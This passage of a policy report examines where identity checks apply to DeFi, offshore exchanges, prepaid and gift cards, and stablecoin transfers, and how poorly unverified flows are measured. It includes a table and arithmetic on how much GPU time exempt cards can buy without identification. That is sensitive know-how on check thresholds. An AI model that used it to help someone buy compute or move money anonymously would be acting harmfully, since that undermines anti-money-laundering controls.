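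A license can bring full identity checks to DeFi. Bermuda has admitted one arrangement, DerivaDex, to a trial scheme with a limit of 1,000 active users. DerivaDex does not hold its customers' funds, but it pays an outside company to authenticate their documents, match their faces to the photographs and verify their addresses. Its operators applied for the license, which operators who want to avoid checks have no reason to do.

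### Can software have a duty?

Many developers object that a law cannot place a duty on software that has no operator. Once they put a program on a blockchain and give up the power to change it, they cannot refuse a customer, ask for a passport or keep a record. If the law held them responsible anyway, they could comply only by not publishing the program. Coin Center, an American group that campaigns for cryptocurrency developers, argues that a money transmitter is someone who takes control of a customer's assets, so developers who never do so should not face criminal liability under money transmission laws.

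FATF accepts much of this. Its standards do not apply to software, and it concedes that supervisors cannot impose anti-money-laundering duties directly on a truly decentralized arrangement. But it argues that many services are decentralized only in their technology, while identifiable people still make the decisions and collect the fees. Dividing the work among several controllers does not remove the duty. Where no one controls a service, FATF recommends working through the businesses around the program, such as exchanges, front ends and stablecoin issuers that can freeze coins.

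Coin Center and FATF still disagree about what a person must control before they have a duty to check customers. If a company runs a front end and sets and collects a fee, but cannot move customers' coins, it has no such duty under Coin Center's test but may well have one under FATF's. FATF's test better fits how these businesses earn money, but it is vaguer. It lists signs of control without setting a threshold, so developers cannot know in advance whether they are breaking the law, which is a serious fault when the penalty may be prison.

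Even a strict rule for front ends would miss customers who send their instructions directly to the program. Reaching them requires a check in the program itself. FATF suggests, for instance, that a program could require cryptographic proof that a regulated business has verified the wallet's owner. Because most DeFi code is public, someone could copy it and leave out the check. However, the copy would start with an empty pool, and the x·y = k rule makes swaps in a small pool expensive. If the pool in the example held only 10 ether and 25,000 USDC, taking out 16,000 USDC would cost nearly 18 ether, or about $44,000. A pool with the check could therefore keep most of its customers as long as its depositors stayed.

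### US law on developers and front ends

As of December 2026, official guidance favors developers in the United States, but no statute protects them. FinCEN said in 2019 that providing software or network tools used by money transmitters does not by itself make someone a money transmitter, according to Traders Union's *U.S. crypto policy debate centers on Clarity Act developer protections*. A later administration could withdraw that guidance.

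In January 2026, U.S. Senators Cynthia Lummis and Ron Wyden proposed a more lasting protection, the *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026*, which would clarify how money transmission laws apply to "non-controlling" developers and providers. The Block reported that a later draft of the Clarity Act, a large bill on cryptocurrency markets, included the proposal. Under that draft, developers who do not hold customers' assets would not be money transmitters.

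The Clarity Act failed a procedural vote in the Senate on September 15, 2026, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Most Democratic opposition concerned other parts of the bill, which critics considered too lenient on the industry. The vote was 49 to 50, and the bill was still pending in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

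On April 13, 2026, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out when a front end for self-custodied wallets can operate without registering as a broker-dealer. Broker-dealers must run a customer identification program, so registration would have required identity checks. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026), the statement covers only crypto assets that count as securities and leaves questions about anti-money-laundering duties unanswered. Pillsbury, another law firm, points out that the statement is not binding and is limited to five years.

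A month earlier, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had given similar relief to the wallet company Phantom. According to the law firm Chapman, Phantom may give users access to regulated derivatives through its wallet without registering as an introducing broker. These decisions concern broker registration, so they do not directly contradict FATF, which treats someone who runs a front end and actively facilitates a financial service as a VASP. But they remove one way a front end could have become subject to identity checks.

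A working group of Japan's financial regulator concluded in December 2025 that companies whose apps connect Japanese residents to decentralized exchanges may need to identify their customers. The group thought that writing and publishing the underlying programs might fall outside the current law.

### Offshore exchanges

An offshore exchange, like a licensed one, takes customers' money or coins, keeps them in its own accounts and wallets, and later lets customers withdraw either. But it serves customers in countries other than the one where it is based, often without a license in those countries. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) explains that the standards require a country to license exchanges created on its territory but let it choose whether to license foreign ones that serve its residents. In FATF's 2025 survey, 80 jurisdictions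 licensed or registered virtual asset service providers, and 37 of those extended the requirement to offshore companies.

An exchange based where supervision is weak can spend less on identity checks and so offer lower prices. Tax can also draw customers offshore. After India introduced a tax on cryptocurrency transactions in 2022, a significant share of trading moved away from exchanges based in India. FATF reports that offshore exchanges commonly accept Indian customers with little or no identity check. However, these customers pay through India's domestic payment system or by card, and withdraw money through locally registered companies, so a bank or another intermediary in India may still have their names on record.

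Large exchanges can have weak checks too. OKX, based in the Seychelles and one of the world's largest, officially excluded Americans but sought them as customers. From 2017 to November 2022 it let people open accounts and trade without an identity check. Until early 2024 it also accepted trades from brokers who did not disclose whom they were acting for. After OKX began checking, some staff advised American customers to give false information. The company pleaded guilty in February 2025 to running an unlicensed money transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $504 million.

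An offshore exchange can also operate through a nested account, which it opens at a larger, licensed exchange and uses to trade on behalf of its own customers. This can be legitimate, because a small exchange may need a larger one to find enough buyers and sellers. The host should then treat the account much as a bank treats an account held by another bank, and find out who the smaller company is and how it checks its customers. If the smaller exchange poses as an ordinary retail user, the host verifies one person and unknowingly serves all of the smaller exchange's customers.

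Estonia's financial intelligence unit found that a licensed exchange, which has since lost its license, had checked the holders of several accounts and accepted them as private customers, but had overlooked signs that they were acting for a business. The accounts traded far too often and too regularly for ordinary people, and the email addresses contained the name of an automated trading platform. The unit later confirmed that the company behind the platform had no license in any country.

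Binance once had the same problem on a larger scale. It let brokers open subaccounts for their clients without adequate controls, and two exchanges that the United States later sanctioned, Suex and Garantex, operated as nested exchanges on its platform. Binance also allowed transactions of up to two bitcoin without an identity check. BestMixer, a service that mixed coins from many people to hide their origin, used several accounts to make thousands of transactions of 1.9 to 2 bitcoin. In a settlement with FinCEN, Binance agreed to stop opening anonymous subaccounts.

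When investigators find a nested account, the host can name the account holder, but only the offshore exchange may know whose coins they were. Some offshore exchanges refuse requests from foreign authorities because they say they have no legal duty to answer. A local license may not solve the problem. Spanish exchanges have told Spain's financial intelligence unit that the customers it asked about belonged to a foreign branch. The supposed branches were independent, unlicensed data-processing companies, which disputed that a foreign authority could ask them for customer information.

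## Prepaid cards, gift cards and vouchers

A server company that takes only card payments may accept a prepaid card bought with cash or cryptocurrency. A prepaid card holds money loaded in advance, which its holder can spend without a bank account. Whether anyone knows who the holder is depends mainly on where the card works, how much it can hold and whether the holder can add money later.

### Kinds of prepaid instrument

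A closed-loop card works only with one merchant or a defined group of merchants, such as a chain of shops, a university campus or a subway. An open-loop card works at almost any merchant on a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. FinCEN (2010) pointed out that closed-loop programs involve a known provider of goods or services at the time of sale. A coffee chain's card can buy only what the chain sells, while an open-loop card may also pay for a rented server.

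A voucher is usually a code that works like a card, and US law treats the two alike. In its *Final Rule* (2011), which answers questions about the US rule, FinCEN expects prepaid credit for songs, games, software or mobile data to count as closed-loop in most cases. Credit that a cloud company sells for use on its own servers would probably count too.

A single-use card holds only the money loaded at purchase and is worthless once the holder has spent it. The holder can add money to a reloadable card, so it can do much of what a bank account does.

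Retailers typically issue their own closed-loop cards or hire a specialist company to issue them. Banks issue most open-loop cards in the United States, while in Europe licensed electronic money companies issue them as well. Another company often designs and markets the card, and a supermarket may sell it. A gift card on a supermarket shelf has no value until the cashier scans it and the issuer activates it. After that, anyone who knows the number and security code can usually spend the balance, so even if the shop knows who bought the card, someone else may be spending the money.

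### Who must identify the holder in the United States

US rules place the main duty on the "provider of prepaid access", normally the company that runs the card program. *Rules for Money Services Businesses*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires the provider to obtain the cardholder's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and to verify their identity. The provider must keep this information for five years after the card's last use.

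The duty covers only what the rule calls a "prepaid program", and the eCFR definition leaves out many low-value cards. A closed-loop card is exempt if no more than $2,000 can be associated with it on any day. FinCEN counts money the holder adds during the day. If a card starts the day with $1,500 and the holder spends $1,000 and reloads $600, the day's total is $2,100 and the card no longer qualifies. The limit applies to each card separately, even if the same person buys two. An exempt closed-loop card may work abroad, and under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Prepaid Access* a shop may refund a very small balance in cash.

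An open-loop card is exempt only up to $1,000, which is also the most that anyone can load, spend or withdraw in a day. It must not work abroad, so an exempt card cannot pay a server company in another country. It also must not let users transfer money to each other, and it can be reloaded only through a bank or similar institution. FinCEN restricts these features because they can hide where the money comes from and where it goes.

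The definition also excludes cards that hold only government benefits or money from certain health accounts. Payroll cards are exempt if they meet the same three conditions as open-loop cards. In most of these cases, an agency or employer already knows who receives the money.

A supermarket that sells prepaid cards usually does not have to identify the buyers. It becomes a "seller of prepaid access", with duties of its own, if it sells cards from a covered program that work before anyone has verified the holder's identity. It also becomes one if it sells a person more than $10,000 of prepaid credit in a day and has no reasonable procedures to prevent such sales. Providers and sellers under the rule must report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more, including patterns that look designed to evade the rules.

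Banks follow separate rules that require them to run a compliance program, identify customers, keep records and report suspicious activity, according to the FDIC's *BSA/AML Regulatory Requirements* (2012). American Banker's *Agencies bank customer ID rules now apply to prepaid cards* reports that regulators told banks to treat cardholders as customers if the card has features typical of a bank account, such as reloading, credit or an overdraft. An ordinary single-use gift card has none of these, so the bank doesn't have to identify its buyer.

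Most cards that people use in place of a bank account therefore require an identity check. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, tells cardholders in *Why am I being asked for personal information* that issuers must verify identity for most types of prepaid accounts. For example, the issuer True Link activates its reloadable Visa card only after it has verified the holder's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, according to its *Identity Verification Requirements*.

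These thresholds date from 2011. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (April 2026) proposed changes to the compliance programs that money services businesses and other financial businesses must run. The thresholds are in a different part of the regulations, which defines the businesses that need such a program.

### The European limit and the change in 2027

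The European Union's limit is much lower. Under the current directive, member states may waive identity checks for some electronic money, a category that includes most open-loop prepaid cards. The directive's chapter *Customer Due Diligence* allows this only if the card holds no more than €150 and can be used only to buy goods and services. The card must also be non-reloadable, or else work in only one member state and have a monthly payment limit of no more than €150. The directive also requires the issuer to monitor transactions and prohibits funding the card with anonymous electronic money. The Irish law reproduced by Better Regulation contains both of these conditions.

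The directive sets a further limit of €50 per transaction for online payments. *Recommendations on AMLR E Money Exemption* (2023), a joint position of industry associations, describes €150 on the card and €50 per online payment as typical of electronic money gift cards. A gift card that works only in one retailer's shops usually doesn't count as electronic money in the EU, so neither limit applies to it.

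The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation replaces these rules on July 10, 2027. The European Commission had proposed requiring at least a simplified check even for low-risk products. The industry associations objected that collecting and verifying names would change how people buy gift cards. Frantz (2024) reports in *How does the new EU anti-money laundering regulation affect e-money products* that the regulation kept the exemption for products of up to €150.

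The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, still narrows the exemption. Supervisors may grant it only for cards that cannot be reloaded, linked to a payment account or exchanged for cash or cryptocurrency. The card must be usable only for buying goods or services from the issuer or "within a network of service providers". Single-use open-loop cards can remain exempt if supervisors decide that this phrase covers a worldwide card network. If supervisors accept only a limited group of shops, issuers of those cards will have to identify the holders. The new conditions are looser in one respect, because they set no separate €50 limit for online payments.

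The regulation will also require banks and payment companies that process card payments for merchants to refuse anonymous prepaid cards from outside the EU, unless technical standards allow an exception for cards with a proven low risk. *Preamble Recitals* (2026), from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, contains a draft of the standards on customer checks, which was out for consultation in February 2026.

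### How much computing power a card can buy

At $2.74 per GPU-hour, eight H100s cost about $16,000 a month. The table compares the limits with that amount, assuming a euro is worth $1.15.

| Limit without an identity check | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|
| US closed-loop card, $2,000 | 91 hours (3.8 days) |
| US open-loop card, $1,000 | 46 hours (1.9 days) |
| EU electronic money, €150 | 8 hours |
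| EU electronic money, one online payment of €50 | 2.6 hours |

The largest balance, $2,000, pays for one H100 for the whole month, or eight for one-eighth of it. But a closed-loop card helps only if the company that accepts it rents out GPUs. A customer who wants to choose among American server companies is limited to $1,000.

A single exempt card therefore can't pay for running a large model for long, but $1,000 rents an H100 for about 15 days, which is enough for a smaller model that fits on one GPU. Renting eight GPUs for a month would take 16 full open-loop cards in the United States or more than 90 of the European ones. The thresholds apply to each card separately, so they alone don't rule this out. However, each card purchase may attract attention, and the server company may refuse each payment.

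### Other limits on prepaid cards

The first digits of a card number identify the issuer and often the type of card, so merchants can recognize and refuse many prepaid cards. Some cloud companies refuse them because they often bill customers at the end of the month for what they have used, and a prepaid card may be empty by then. A company that charges in advance has less reason to refuse prepaid cards.

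Merchants can also compare the billing address a customer enters with the one on file with the issuer. If nobody has registered the card, the issuer has no address to compare. Even a match is weak evidence of identity, because it shows only that the two addresses agree.

Many sellers use fraud-scoring software, which estimates the risk of a payment from signals such as the type of card, the customer's device and network address, and how many cards the customer has recently tried. A new account that orders expensive GPUs and pays with several prepaid cards looks much like one using stolen cards. Sellers run these checks to avoid losing money, and the checks may stop an anonymous buyer without revealing who the buyer is.

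Activation records can be more useful to an investigator. The issuer normally knows which shop activated a card, when and for how much. The shop may know how the buyer paid, and its cameras may have recorded the sale. For covered programs, QuickCEN's *Additional records to be maintained by providers and sellers of prepaid access* reproduces a requirement to keep, for five years, the records needed to reconstruct activations, loads and purchases. Someone who buys a gift card with a bank card in their own name can therefore be easy to find, even though no one asked for identification. If the buyer paid in cash and gave the card away, the records may lead no further than the shop.

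### What the fraud figures measure

The best-known official figures on gift card abuse come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects consumer complaints. Scammers typically pose as a government office, a company or a relative, tell the victim to buy gift cards and ask for the card numbers. FTC (2020) counted nearly $245 million in such payments from 2018 to late 2020. 97ZOK's *Gift Card Scams Cost Americans $212 Million* gives more than 41,000 reports and $212 million in losses for a single year, apparently 2024, but these figures include prepaid cards. Losses in the first three quarters of 2025 were already $199 million.

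The average loss is about $5,200 per report, more than twice what an exempt closed-loop card may hold. A few very large losses may raise this average, but many victims probably bought several cards. A limit on the value of each card evidently doesn't stop people from spending much more than that limit on gift cards.

Gift cards nonetheless account for a small part of reported fraud losses. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) puts total losses for 2024 at $12.5 billion, including $2.09 billion paid by bank transfer and $1.42 billion in cryptocurrency. If the $212 million is for the same year, it is about 1.7% of the total. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that the total rose to $15.9 billion in 2025, and that bank payments and cryptocurrency again accounted for the largest losses. An FTC official told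 the newspaper that reported losses are only a fraction of actual ones.

None of these figures measures how much people spend without an identity check. A victim who buys gift cards with their own bank card may be fully identified, while the scammer who spends the codes is not. The figures also leave out everyone who buys a gift card for an ordinary purpose, or who uses one to pay a server company without giving a name. Unverified spending could be far larger than the reported losses, and a rise in gift card fraud does not necessarily mean that unverified spending has grown.

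### Cards and gift cards funded with cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency-funded card lets its holder pay merchants that don't accept cryptocurrency. With some cards, the holder deposits coins with a company, which sells enough of them to cover each purchase. With others, the holder keeps the coins in a wallet they control and authorizes a smart contract to take stablecoins from it for each purchase. Either way, the merchant receives ordinary money through the card network. The merchant's records show a card payment and the blockchain shows coins going to the card company or its contract, so an investigator needs the card company's records to connect the two.

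The US definition of prepaid access doesn't mention cryptocurrency, but FinCEN has explained that an open-loop card loses its exemption if someone can add money or its value through a business that is not a bank or similar institution. A card that a cryptocurrency company tops up from a customer's wallet therefore seems to lose the exemption, whatever the amount. If a bank issues the card, the ability to reload it also makes the holder the bank's customer. So the holder of a reloadable card should face an identity check, even if no one checked them when they obtained the coins.

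The rules are less clear for a single-use card bought with cryptocurrency. Such a card can't be reloaded, so it may stay within the $1,000 exemption if it meets the other conditions. The business that sells it might still have duties as a money transmitter, but the US definition excludes businesses that only provide prepaid access and those that transfer funds only as part of selling goods or services. Whether the seller has these duties can depend on what it sells and who holds the customer's money.

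The EU's 2027 regulation will require cryptocurrency companies to identify and verify their customers even for one-off transactions below €1,000, and to carry out the full set of checks from €1,000 upward. A cryptocurrency company that exchanges coins for a card balance would therefore have to verify the customer's identity whatever the amount. The €150 exemption excludes cards whose balance can be turned into cryptocurrency, but it does not exclude cards bought with cryptocurrency. A shop that sells one retailer's gift cards for bitcoin may be able to argue that it is selling merchandise and is not a cryptocurrency company.

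Gift card resellers typically buy codes from retailers or distributors with ordinary money and sell them to customers for cryptocurrency. The retailer knows the distributor or reseller, but the reseller may know only the customer's wallet and email addresses. US rules don't treat a company as a seller of prepaid access merely because it supplies cards to another business for resale. To link a cryptocurrency payment to the goods bought with the card, an investigator needs the reseller's record of which customer received which code.

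## How much money moves without identity checks

Nobody knows how much money moves through these channels. No one publishes figures for unverified spending with prepaid cards. Anyone can read public blockchains, but the companies that analyze them disagree widely about how many transfers are peer-to-peer, meaning that neither side is a VASP or other regulated business. FATF tried to measure these transfers and reported in July 2026 that the companies' data differed too much for it to give definitive figures.

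Most governments have not tried to measure how much money moves without identity checks. In FATF's 2026 survey, only 31 of 133 jurisdictions said that they collect and assess data on peer-to-peer transfers. Of the 66 that rated the risk of such transfers, 58 rated it high, five medium and three low. If the same jurisdictions answered both questions, at least 27 rated the risk high without collecting data on the size of the market. Such a rating can be reasonable, since a small payment can do a lot of harm, but it is not evidence that a lot of money moves this way.

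### Why the estimates differ

All analysts start from the same ledger, which lists addresses and amounts but no owners. To tell whether a transfer involved an exchange, they must work out which addresses belong to exchanges. One method is clustering, which groups addresses that seem to have the same owner. For example, if a single bitcoin payment draws on coins at three addresses, one person or company probably holds all three keys. Exchanges keep creating new addresses, so no analyst's list is complete. An exchange address missing from the list looks like a private wallet, which makes the estimated peer-to-peer share too high. Clustering can also wrongly assign a private wallet to an exchange, which makes the estimate too low.

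Analysts also have to decide which transfers to ignore. A bitcoin payment usually spends all the coins from an earlier receipt and returns the change to the sender, often at a new address. If someone who received 1 bitcoin pays 0.1 to a shop, the payment creates one entry of 0.1 and another of 0.9. An analyst who doesn't recognize the 0.9 as change counts ten times what the customer paid. Stablecoin payments produce no change, but exchanges move coins between their own wallets, and trading programs repeatedly send the same coins back and forth. Rolfe's *The Stablecoin Volume Illusion* reports that Visa's analytics service recorded $4.6 trillion of stablecoin transfers in 30 days, but only $1.1 trillion after filtering out bots, transfers within exchanges and similar activity.

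Estimates of stablecoin volume for the whole of 2025 differ even more:

- Gopinath, Calder and colleagues (2026), in *Stablecoins and Anonymous Money*, count about $51 trillion on blockchains for USDT and USDC alone.
- The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, gives $28 trillion for all stablecoins in *Anchoring trust in money* (2026).
- The consulting firm BCG arrives at about $3 trillion in its *Digital Assets Intelligence Hub*, after removing bots, internal transfers and intermediate steps.
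- McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments* counts only payments such as wages and suppliers' bills, and finds about $390 billion.

The highest figure is about 130 times the lowest, mainly because they measure different things. None of them measures unverified money.

Estimates also depend on whether they measure the number of transfers, their total value, or holdings. A count of transfers treats a $5 payment the same as a $5 million one, while a few very large transfers can make up most of the total value. Data on holdings show where the coins are on a given day but not how often they move.

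### A chain of transfers between two exchanges

Even a complete list of exchange addresses would not show how much money is unverified. Suppose a customer withdraws $16,000 in stablecoins from one exchange. The coins make n transfers between private wallets, and the last holder deposits them at another exchange. The ledger then contains n + 2 transfers of $16,000, namely the withdrawal, the n private transfers and the deposit. The peer-to-peer share of the value is

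(n × 16,000) / ((n + 2) × 16,000) = n / (n + 2).

If money is withdrawn from an exchange, sent through one private transfer and then deposited at an exchange, private transfers make up 33% of all the transfers, and with eight private transfers they make up 80%. But the amount of money is the same, and in both cases the exchanges know who withdrew it and who deposited it.

The eight private transfers could be one person moving coins through nine of their own wallets, or payments along a chain of nine people, of whom the exchanges have identified only the first and last. The peer-to-peer share is 80% in both cases, so a high share could mean a lot of unverified money or none.

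A low peer-to-peer share can also mislead, because a transfer between two exchanges isn't counted as peer-to-peer even if one of them never checks its customers' identities.

### Seven answers for bitcoin

The most direct test of the analytics companies is FATF (2021), which asked seven of them, including Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs, what share of bitcoin transfers from 2016 to 2020 had no virtual asset service provider (VASP) on either side. By value, four companies found around 50%, and the other three found 3%, 16% and 85%. Six companies also answered by number of transfers. Four of them found about 60%, and the other two found 13% and 25%.

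Each company used its own list of addresses and its own definition of a VASP, so FATF concluded that it could not give a number. However, none of the companies found a clear shift toward peer-to-peer transfers over the five years. The trends are better evidence than the levels, because a company that mislabels addresses the same way every year can still detect a change. There were signs of an increase for ether and USDT, but fewer companies supplied data for them.

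Recent research has concentrated on stablecoins, which accounted for 30% of the value of all cryptocurrency transactions on blockchains in 2025, according to FATF. The newer estimates therefore leave out most of the market, but they cover the coins most practical for paying a bill in dollars.

### Who holds the stablecoins

The economist Gita Gopinath and three colleagues estimated where people keep USDT and USDC, using address labels from the company Artemis Analytics. As of May 2026, self-custodied wallets held about $132 billion of the $190 billion in USDT and $61 billion of the $80 billion in USDC. Together that is about $192 billion, or 71% of the combined value of the two coins. Exchanges outside the United States held about $70 billion, and American exchanges only $7 billion. There are about $2.5 trillion in dollar notes and coins, 13 times the amount in self-custodied wallets.

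Live Bitcoin News' *65% of CEX Stablecoins Sit on Binance, Says CryptoQuant* (2026) reports that Binance held $47.5 billion of the two coins, or 65% of the total at exchanges. That implies a total of $73 billion, close to the $77 billion in the Artemis data, although CryptoQuant and Artemis could be missing the same addresses.

The $192 billion is harder to interpret. The three categories add up to almost all the coins in existence, so "self-custody" seems to include everything not at a known exchange, even coins deposited in DeFi programs. These deposits are large. The Kansas City Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, estimated that $146.6 billion in stablecoins, or 48.8% of the total, was in use for trading and related finance in November 2025. If exchanges had about $77 billion of this, roughly $70 billion was in DeFi and similar services.

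The analytics company Dune reports that only 23% of the stablecoin supply is at addresses it cannot identify. This figure and the 71% can both be right, because an analyst may recognize an address as a lending program or an issuer's treasury even though no exchange holds its coins. But recognizing the type of address does not verify its owner's identity, so the 23% is not the unverified share either.

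Many people with self-custodied wallets have passed an identity check at an exchange. The trading firm Keyrock counts $13.7 trillion in withdrawals from exchanges to self-custodied wallets since 2022. That is more than 40 times the value of all stablecoins, so the same coins must have left exchanges repeatedly.

The self-custodied share is highest on Tron, a blockchain that carries much of the trade in USDT. It is about 95% of $89 billion there, according to Gopinath's lecture *Stablecoins and anonymous money* (2026). Gopinath also notes that analysts can identify the fewest addresses on the busiest blockchains. Some of the 95% may therefore belong to exchanges whose addresses nobody has labeled.

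### Transfers between private wallets

Gopinath and colleagues measured transfers only on Ethereum, where they could identify exchange addresses best, and left out DeFi and transfers within a single exchange. In the first three months of 2026, transfers between two self-custodied wallets made up 46.8% of USDC transfers by value and 48.7% of USDT transfers. The USDC share was 15.4% in 2023. From January 2023 to March 2026, transfers between self-custodied wallets totaled $3.4 trillion for the two coins combined, or about $1 trillion a year.

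This is the best evidence that peer-to-peer transfers are growing, but unverified money may not be growing as fast. In early 2026, transfers between a wallet and an exchange made up 38.7% of the value of USDC transfers. If all these coins came from an exchange and later returned to one, as in the example above, each round trip would include two such transfers. The average dollar would then have moved between private wallets 2 × 46.8 / 38.7 = 2.4 times in between. The same calculation for 2023 gives 0.8. The whole increase could therefore have come from slightly longer chains between identified customers, or it could have come from coins that circulate among private wallets and never return to an exchange.

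Governments would also need to know which of these transfers involve their own residents, and the data on this are even worse. Gopinath reports that Artemis could assign only about 11% of holdings to a country, using network addresses that are easy to disguise. Lewrick, an economist at the BIS, describes a method that divides each exchange's flows by the location of its users. If 10% of the people using an exchange's app are in Germany, the method assigns 10% of the exchange's flows to Germany. The method doesn't work for transfers between two private wallets, because they involve no exchange.

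*Decrypting Crypto* (Reuter, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, used machine learning to estimate where stablecoin users were. It covers $2 trillion of transactions in 2024 and attributes $633 billion to North America and $519 billion to Asia and the Pacific. Flows were largest relative to GDP in Latin America and the Caribbean, at 7.7%. Regional estimates are of limited use to national regulators, which may be one reason so few of them collect data.

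### Trading in DeFi and on exchanges

According to Gopinath and colleagues, trading in USDT and USDC on centralized exchanges came to $9.0 trillion in 2024, compared with $5.2 trillion of activity in DeFi. In 2025, DeFi activity rose to $29.9 trillion, while exchange trading came to $10.4 trillion. In the first three months of 2026, DeFi activity was almost ten times as large as exchange trading. Nearly all the growth came from USDC. For USDT, exchanges still had about twice the volume of DeFi in 2025.

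Most DeFi programs accept any wallet, but these figures can overstate how much money moves through them without identity checks because they count the same money each time it is traded. For example, a program that sends $1 million through a pool 1,000 times in a day adds $1 billion to the volume. Crystal Intelligence, another analytics company, grouped the addresses that traded stablecoins on decentralized exchanges in June 2026 by their behavior. On Ethereum and compatible blockchains, about 7,200 addresses, or 0.17% of the total, accounted for 63% of the volume, while four million ordinary wallets accounted for 7%.

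The busiest addresses mostly belong to automated systems, and some of their owners have probably passed identity checks at exchanges. DeFi volume is therefore a poor measure of how much money unidentified people have, but it does show that the market is big enough for them to trade in.

### Payments

McKinsey worked with Artemis to identify stablecoin transfers that looked like payments for goods, services, wages or remittances. These totaled about $390 billion in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure but only about 0.02% of all payments worldwide. Payments between businesses made up $226 billion, and wages and remittances about $90 billion. Spending with cards linked to stablecoins was only $4.5 billion, though it had grown almost eightfold in a year.

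BCG estimates $350 billion to $550 billion for the same year, in about 650 million payments, or about $540 to $850 per payment on average. The two firms used different data companies, so their agreement gives some confidence in the rough size. But the ledger doesn't record what a transfer was for, so both firms had to infer it from patterns. The IMF working paper *Stablecoins and the Future of Payments* (2026) uses data from the analytics company Allium to estimate that fewer than 10% of stablecoin transactions on blockchains are between genuine users.

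Some of these payments did go through identity checks. McKinsey found that almost all the activity came from Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan, and that most of the value was in payments between businesses. Many of those businesses probably used a licensed exchange or payment company that had checked their identity. The estimates don't separate these businesses from customers who paid from a wallet that no one has linked to a name.

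### Unverified money and illicit money

FATF reports that Chainalysis counted $154 billion of illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2025, of which 84%, or about $129 billion, was in stablecoins. The total covers money received by addresses that Chainalysis has connected to crime, whether or not anyone checked the sender's identity. It therefore includes some transfers from verified accounts, such as when a fraud victim buys coins at a licensed exchange and sends them to the swindler. It also leaves out legal transfers made without identity checks, such as when someone moves savings from a phone wallet to a hardware wallet.

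Much illicit money passes through virtual asset service providers (VASPs), because criminals usually want to turn it into ordinary money eventually. Some VASPs are unlicensed or do little to check identities. According to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that launched its own stablecoin, laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean thefts. FATF's 2021 comparison found more identified illicit bitcoin transfers that didn't involve a VASP than ones that did. But it counted only direct transfers, and some of the blockchain analytics companies that supplied the data said that much of the money reached a VASP later.

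Most unverified transfers are probably lawful, and Gopinath does not claim that most activity in self-custodied wallets is illicit. Even if Chainalysis's entire illicit total of $154 billion had moved between private wallets on Ethereum, it would be only about 15% of the $1 trillion that moves between them in an average year. The true share could be higher, because Chainalysis can count only money linked to criminal addresses it knows about. FATF warned in 2021 that such totals are likely minimums and generally leave out crimes whose proceeds began as ordinary money, such as drug sales for cash.

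How large crime appears also depends on the total it is compared with. The $129 billion in illicit stablecoin transactions is about 0.25% of the $51 trillion in unfiltered volume, about 4% of BCG's $3 trillion, and equal to a third of the payments McKinsey counted. A low percentage of the unfiltered volume is weak evidence that crime is rare, because trading programs can increase that volume without adding honest users.

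### What the estimates measure

| Estimate | What it shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| 3% to 85% of bitcoin value moved without a VASP, 2016–2020 (FATF) | How far seven companies disagreed about the same ledger | The true share |
| 71% of USDT and USDC in self-custody, May 2026 (Gopinath and colleagues) | Coins that are not at a known exchange | Whether anyone has checked the owners |
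| 47% to 49% of Ethereum transfer value between self-custodied wallets, early 2026 (Gopinath) | Growth in direct transfers of two stablecoins | How much changed owners, or came from unverified people |
| $29.9 trillion in DeFi against $10.4 trillion on exchanges, 2025 (Gopinath and colleagues) | Heavy use of programs that mostly ask for no name | How many people trade, or how much money they have |
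| $390 billion in stablecoin payments, 2025 (McKinsey) | The rough size of real payments | Which payers were unverified |
| $154 billion in illicit transactions, 2025 (Chainalysis, in FATF) | Money that reached known criminal addresses | Undiscovered crime, or lawful unverified money |

None of these estimates separately measures the cryptocurrency that people spend on goods and services without anyone ever cashing it out. This amount matters most for unverified purchases of computing power, because such spending avoids the identity check that regulators rely on when people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. If a server company accepts stablecoins and uses them to pay its suppliers, the coins may not reach an exchange for a long time.

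An analyst measuring such spending would have to know that the recipient was selling something, that the transfer was the price, and what the seller did with the coins afterward. Existing estimates of payments leave out the last of these. Allium's *Stablecoin Payments*, for example, counts a transfer as a payment whether the seller keeps the coins or cashes them out. Even a full record of the seller's wallet might not be enough. If a company receives coins from 1,000 customers at one address and later sells half the coins, nobody can tell which customers' coins it sold.

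The estimates of $350 billion to $550 billion a year are a rough upper limit on such spending in stablecoins, because they include payments that sellers later cashed out. There is no comparable minimum. A $16,000 payment to rent eight GPUs for a month would be one of the 650 million payments in BCG's count for 2025, and a reader could not tell from the total whether anyone had checked the customer's identity.

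## What the travel rule reaches and what it misses

The travel rule is the main legal attempt to attach names to payments like this one. When a bank or VASP sends money for a customer, the rule requires it to find out who the sender and recipient are and pass both names to the company receiving the money.

### From bank wires to cryptocurrency

The United States adopted the travel rule for banks in 1995. Before then, wire transfers often reached the recipient's bank with little information about the sender, so investigators had to reconstruct suspicious payments bank by bank. FATF adopted a similar standard for wire transfers, now Recommendation 16, in 2001, soon after the September 11 attacks. It brought cryptocurrency businesses under its standards in October 2018 (FATF, 2026) and adopted the detailed text extending the travel rule to them in June 2019.

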